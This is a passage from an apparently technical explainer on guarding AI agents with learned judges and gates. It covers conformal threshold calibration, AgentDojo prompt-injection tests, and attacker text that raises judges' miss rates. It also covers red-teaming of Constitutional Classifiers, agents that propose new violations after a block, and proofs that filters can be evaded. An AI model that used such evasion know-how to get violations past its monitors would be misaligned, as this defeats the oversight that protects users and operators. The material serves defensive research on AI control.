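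Extra information can lower the curve if the judge is able to use it, and it never raises the curve, since a gate can always ignore it. Ray tested this with 123 pairs of identical tool calls. In each pair, the instruction for one call came from the user, and the instruction for the other came from a tool result, which has no authority to give instructions. A judge that reads only the call can only guess which is which. When the judge could also read the source, a model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised call a higher score in 116 pairs. A model with 3 billion did so in 15 pairs and gave equal scores in the rest, and one with half a billion gave equal scores in all 123.

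### How misses add up

An agent takes many steps, and a single missed violation may be enough to cause harm. If a judge misses 5% of violations and the agent proposes ten, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If each of the ten steps has a 10% chance of being a violation, the probability of a missed violation is 0.5% per step, and the probability of at least one in ten steps is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 5%. A judge that is adequate for an agent that rarely proposes violations can therefore be inadequate when the agent is under attack.

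These calculations assume the judge's errors are independent. If the ten emails were nearly identical, the judge might miss all of them or none, and the risk would stay at 5%. If it never missed more than one of the ten, the risk would be 50%.

To keep the total chance of a miss at 5% over ten violating steps, the judge can miss only about 0.5% of violations at each step. The three-score judge could achieve that if the gate blocked every email scored high or medium and nine-tenths of those scored low, but the gate would then stop 93% of permitted emails.

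### A certificate for a fallible judge

Ray gives a way to choose the threshold so that the total risk stays below a limit δ over a run of at most *H* steps. It uses conformal prediction, the method that Lindemann and colleagues applied to predicted robustness scores:

1. Divide δ by *H* to get the permitted miss rate at each step.
2. Collect *n* examples of violations, have the judge score them, and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
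3. Take the score at position *k* = ⌊(*n* + 1)δ/*H*⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down, and use it as the threshold.
4. Block every action that scores at or above the threshold. If *k* is zero, block everything.

If the new violation is exchangeable with the collected ones, the ranking argument used for robustness scores applies here too. The violation scores below the threshold with probability at most *k*/(*n* + 1), which is at most δ/*H*. The probability of at least one such error over *H* steps is therefore at most δ, whether or not the errors are independent.

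With δ = 5% and *H* = 10, the gate needs at least 199 examples of violations. With fewer, *k* is zero and the gate blocks everything. This makes the assistant useless but still satisfies the certificate, which limits missed violations but not false blocks.

Even with a good judge, a gate can block many permitted actions. Ray simulated a judge that gives a random violation a higher score than a random permitted action about 96% of the time. With a risk limit of 5%, the measured risk over 20 violating steps was 4.9%, so the certificate held. But the distributions in the simulation imply that the gate also blocked about 62% of permitted actions.

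The certificate depends on people having labelled the collected violations correctly, and on those violations being of the same kinds, in the same proportions, as the ones the assistant will propose. Like Lindemann and colleagues' guarantee, it holds on average over possible sets of examples. A variant calibrates on whole runs, using the lowest score that any violation received in each run, which avoids dividing by *H*. For a 5% limit, this needs at least 19 runs instead of 199 violations, but the runs must be exchangeable with future ones.

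### When an attacker can change the judge's input

An attacker who can add text to what the judge reads can make new violations look unlike the collected ones. Ray considers an attacker who may make changes up to a fixed size, such as inserting a limited number of tokens (short pieces of text), while the action itself stays the same. Let η be the largest increase in the miss rate that such changes can cause at any threshold. The risk over the run is then at most

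min(1, δ + *H*η).

With δ = 0.05, *H* = 10 and η = 0.2, the sum is 0.05 + 2 = 2.05, so the bound is 1. The certificate guarantees only that the risk is at most 100%, which is true of any gate. The same happens whenever η is at least 0.095.

Although a vacuous bound doesn't prove that an attack will succeed, the actual risk can still be high. If the attacker raises the miss rate from 0.5% to 20.5% at each of ten violating steps and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one violation gets through is about 90%.

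The firm can restore the certificate by calibrating to a stricter target, δ/*H* − η. In this example, that works only if η is below half a percentage point. Someone also has to show that η stays below that limit for every change the attacker could make. Testing particular texts isn't enough, because it can only show that η is at least a certain size.

Ray measured how one fixed 16-token text affected 11 judges, using 35 violations and a threshold of 0.5. For eight judges, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points, with the largest increase from 11.4% to 71.4%. The results for the other three were inconclusive, and two of them, both Claude models, missed slightly fewer violations with the text. A test of one text at one threshold is weak evidence about the worst case, but even the smallest of the eight increases was about 40 times what the certificate in the example could tolerate.

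### Twenty-three judges on 132 items

Ray also compared 23 judges on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, counting the 97 user requests as permitted and the 35 attacker goals as violations. The probability that a judge scored a random violation above a random permitted request ranged from 66% to 86%. Larger models were not consistently better.

With a 5% limit on misses for a single step, the calibrated threshold made every judge block everything because there were too few violations to calibrate on. Ray used half of the items for calibration and half for testing, so each half held only 17 or 18 violations, and a 5% limit needs at least 19. A much better judge would also have blocked everything.

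Ray used Google's Gemma 2 9B as a reference judge. With the miss rate limited to 10%, it missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of permitted requests. With a 20% limit, it missed 13.8%, but the true rate could plausibly have been as high as 26.4%, so Ray could not confirm that it met the limit. Ray tried four limits on each judge, for 92 combinations. The gate blocked everything in 24 of them, and Ray could confirm for only 26 that the miss rate was within the limit.

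The judges read each instruction without the conversation around it. Some attackers' goals look like ordinary requests unless the reader knows they came from a stranger. The missing context probably lowered the scores, and it limits what the test can show about judges that read a full record of the run.

A safety classifier built for one purpose may also do poorly at another. Meta's Llama Guard 3, which screens text for harmful content, flagged 85% of the violations in a small set of tool calls that Ray assembled, but only 54% of the AgentDojo attacks. It wrongly flagged about 10% of the permitted items in each set.

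### What the agent does after a block

To measure the effect on a working agent, Ray ran 949 episodes with each of two gates and without a gate. The agent was a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, and the judges were the same model and its 3B version:

| Judge | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

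The 3B gate cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked most of the calls the agent attempted. If each attack needed a single call, blocking the same share of calls at random in each of AgentDojo's four settings would have left about 14 successful attacks, so the judge's choices account for only part of the reduction. In the office setting, where no attack succeeded even without a gate, the 3B gate blocked 85% of calls and reduced completed tasks from 26.4% to 16.3%. The 7B gate's smaller effect on attacks could be due to chance.

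Ray then repeated 389 of these episodes and paired each run that used the 3B gate with a run of the same task and attack without it. In 34 pairs the attack succeeded only without the gate, and in 5 only with it. For the 7B gate, the numbers were 29 and 22.

A gate can cause new attacks because the agent carries on after a refusal. It may try another tool, read another document or return to an instruction it had passed over, and so propose a violation it otherwise would not have. Ray takes the gate-only attacks as proof of this effect, but they are weaker evidence than that because the models behaved differently between runs. The number of successful attacks without a gate fell from 45 to 38 in the repeat, so some pairs would probably have differed even if neither run had a gate.

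Regardless of these numbers, the effect means that developers have to test the agent with the gate in place. Two assistants might behave identically as long as the gate allows everything. When it refuses an email, one reports the refusal to the employee and stops, while the other proposes a new email that may also contain personal data. Recordings made without a gate don't show this difference, even though the gate has more emails to check from the second assistant. Ray proves that no method using only such recordings and the judge's scores can determine, for every agent, how many permitted actions a gate must block to reach a given level of safety.

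A gate can also perform better if it keeps a record of its refusals. In a two-step model that Ray analysed exactly, the second proposal is a violation 60% of the time if the gate has just blocked a high-scoring one, but only 2% of the time if it has just blocked a low-scoring one. The judge gives the second proposal the same score in both cases. With the risk limited to 5%, the best gate with a memory blocked an average of 0.55 permitted proposals per run, compared with 0.86 for the best gate that used only the current score and the step number.

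### Judges in production

Some AI companies already use learned judges to prevent jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give harmful information despite its safeguards. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are among the best documented. Developers write a "constitution", a list of harmful and harmless topics, and train the classifiers on examples that language models generate from it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that including the harmless topics improved robustness by more than 40%, probably because they help the classifier learn where the boundary between harmful and harmless lies.

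The original system used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a series of successors, all aimed at questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The main changes were to the information the judge receives:

- An exchange classifier reads the answer together with the prompt, because some answers look harmless on their own.
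- A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the guarded model's own internal activations while it writes. This costs almost nothing, since the model has already computed them.
- In the final system, the probe checks everything and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores.

The probe and the larger classifier made less similar errors than two separate classifiers did, so combining them helped more. This is consistent with the trade-off curve, since the activations give the probe information that a text-only classifier lacks.

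People tried to break each system for a reward. A serious vulnerability was an attack that got answers to more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers:

| System | Relative computing cost | Attempts | Serious vulnerabilities | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
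| Two-stage version | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The last refusal rate comes from December 2025, when the team ran the final version on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, which records a system's decisions without acting on them. It would have refused 0.05% of queries, counting any that deserved refusal. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with the 0.38% reported for the original system in 2025, but their own build of the previous generation already refused only 0.073%.

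The final version clearly saves compute, but its gain in robustness is less certain. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities, so finding only one could be luck. Nobody in the test found an attack on the final version that got all eight questions answered in that much detail. Nobody in the reward programme found one for the two-stage version either, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

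These refusal rates are far below those of Ray's judges, probably because few users ask about such weapons. A classifier can be cautious about a rare subject without affecting many people. Personal data appears in a large share of office emails, so a cautious classifier for policy C would affect many people.

Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) lists eight error rates to minimise, including false alarms on ordinary long texts and misses on attacks spread over several turns. Long texts and known jailbreaks appear only in the test data, which helps show how well the probe works on inputs unlike its training data.

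### Three impossibility arguments

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue that filters based on meaning can never be reliable. One of their two proofs uses Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide for every program, from its text, whether its behaviour belongs to a given class, unless the class contains all behaviours or none. No filter can therefore tell, for every program a model might read or write, whether it is harmful. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because it assumes unlimited memory, but the problem remains hard in practice.

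Their other proof concerns a filter that reads only the model's output. It assumes that the model can rewrite its answer in any reversible code, and that a coded version of a forbidden answer is also forbidden if the user can decode it. For any permitted text and any forbidden one, some code turns the forbidden text into the permitted one. The filter cannot determine which codes the user can reverse, so it would have to forbid the permitted text too. It must therefore allow everything or nothing. This proof does not cover a filter that also reads the prompt, such as an exchange classifier.

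In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) study filters with less computing power than the model they guard. They assume that there are time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve. An attacker can then hide a harmful request in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter does not. The researchers prove that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.

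They also prove a result about output filters, which holds even if the filter has more time than the model. For every model, there is another model and a definition of harm such that the second model's outputs are harmful but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's. Both theorems concern specially constructed models, as Ball and colleagues acknowledge for the prompt filters. The theorems rule out a general method that works for every model, but a filter could still work for a particular model. The paper's conclusion is about filters outside the model, so it doesn't directly apply to a probe that reads the model's activations.

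*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) makes the broadest claim. Vassilev's employer NIST, the US standards institute, summarised it in June 2026 as a proof that no finite set of guardrails is universally robust against adversarial prompts. The argument adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem and concerns statements of the form "every program that outputs the prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits". Suppose a checker could prove such a statement for a forbidden prompt *x* and a very large *n*. A short program could then search through all prompts and proofs until it found that *x*, and output it. But that program would be shorter than *n* bits, which contradicts the statement.

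Vassilev's proof does not support the conclusion that some adversarial prompts evade any policy. The contradiction shows only that the checker cannot prove certain facts about the length of programs, and a guardrail can recognise every forbidden prompt without proving such facts. For example, a rule against prompts containing the word "salary" forbids infinitely many prompts, and a simple search recognises each of them even though it can prove nothing about program lengths.

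NIST advises searching constantly for new attacks, updating the guardrails and limiting the damage when an attack succeeds. The many known jailbreaks are enough to justify this advice, whether or not the theorem holds.

### Conditions that code can still decide

Exact checks on explicit predicates remain possible despite these arguments. Rice's theorem concerns everything a program might do, while the gate for policy B checks one proposed transfer. Encoding the output doesn't help an attacker get past that gate, because the bank pays the account number in the call. Ball and colleagues point out that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to determine. Glukhov and colleagues themselves recommend access controls and, where a model would still be useful, limiting its outputs to approved templates.

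Exact checks can also reduce how often the gate needs a judge. Suppose the assistant sends ten emails in a run and nine go to addresses on the approved list. The gate can decide those nine from the list alone, so *H* falls from 10 to 1. With δ = 0.05 and η = 0.2, the bound on the risk falls from 100% to 25%, and calibration needs 19 examples of violations instead of 199. The firm could also do without the judge by forbidding all email to unlisted addresses. The gate could enforce that rule exactly, but the rule would block every harmless email to a new supplier.
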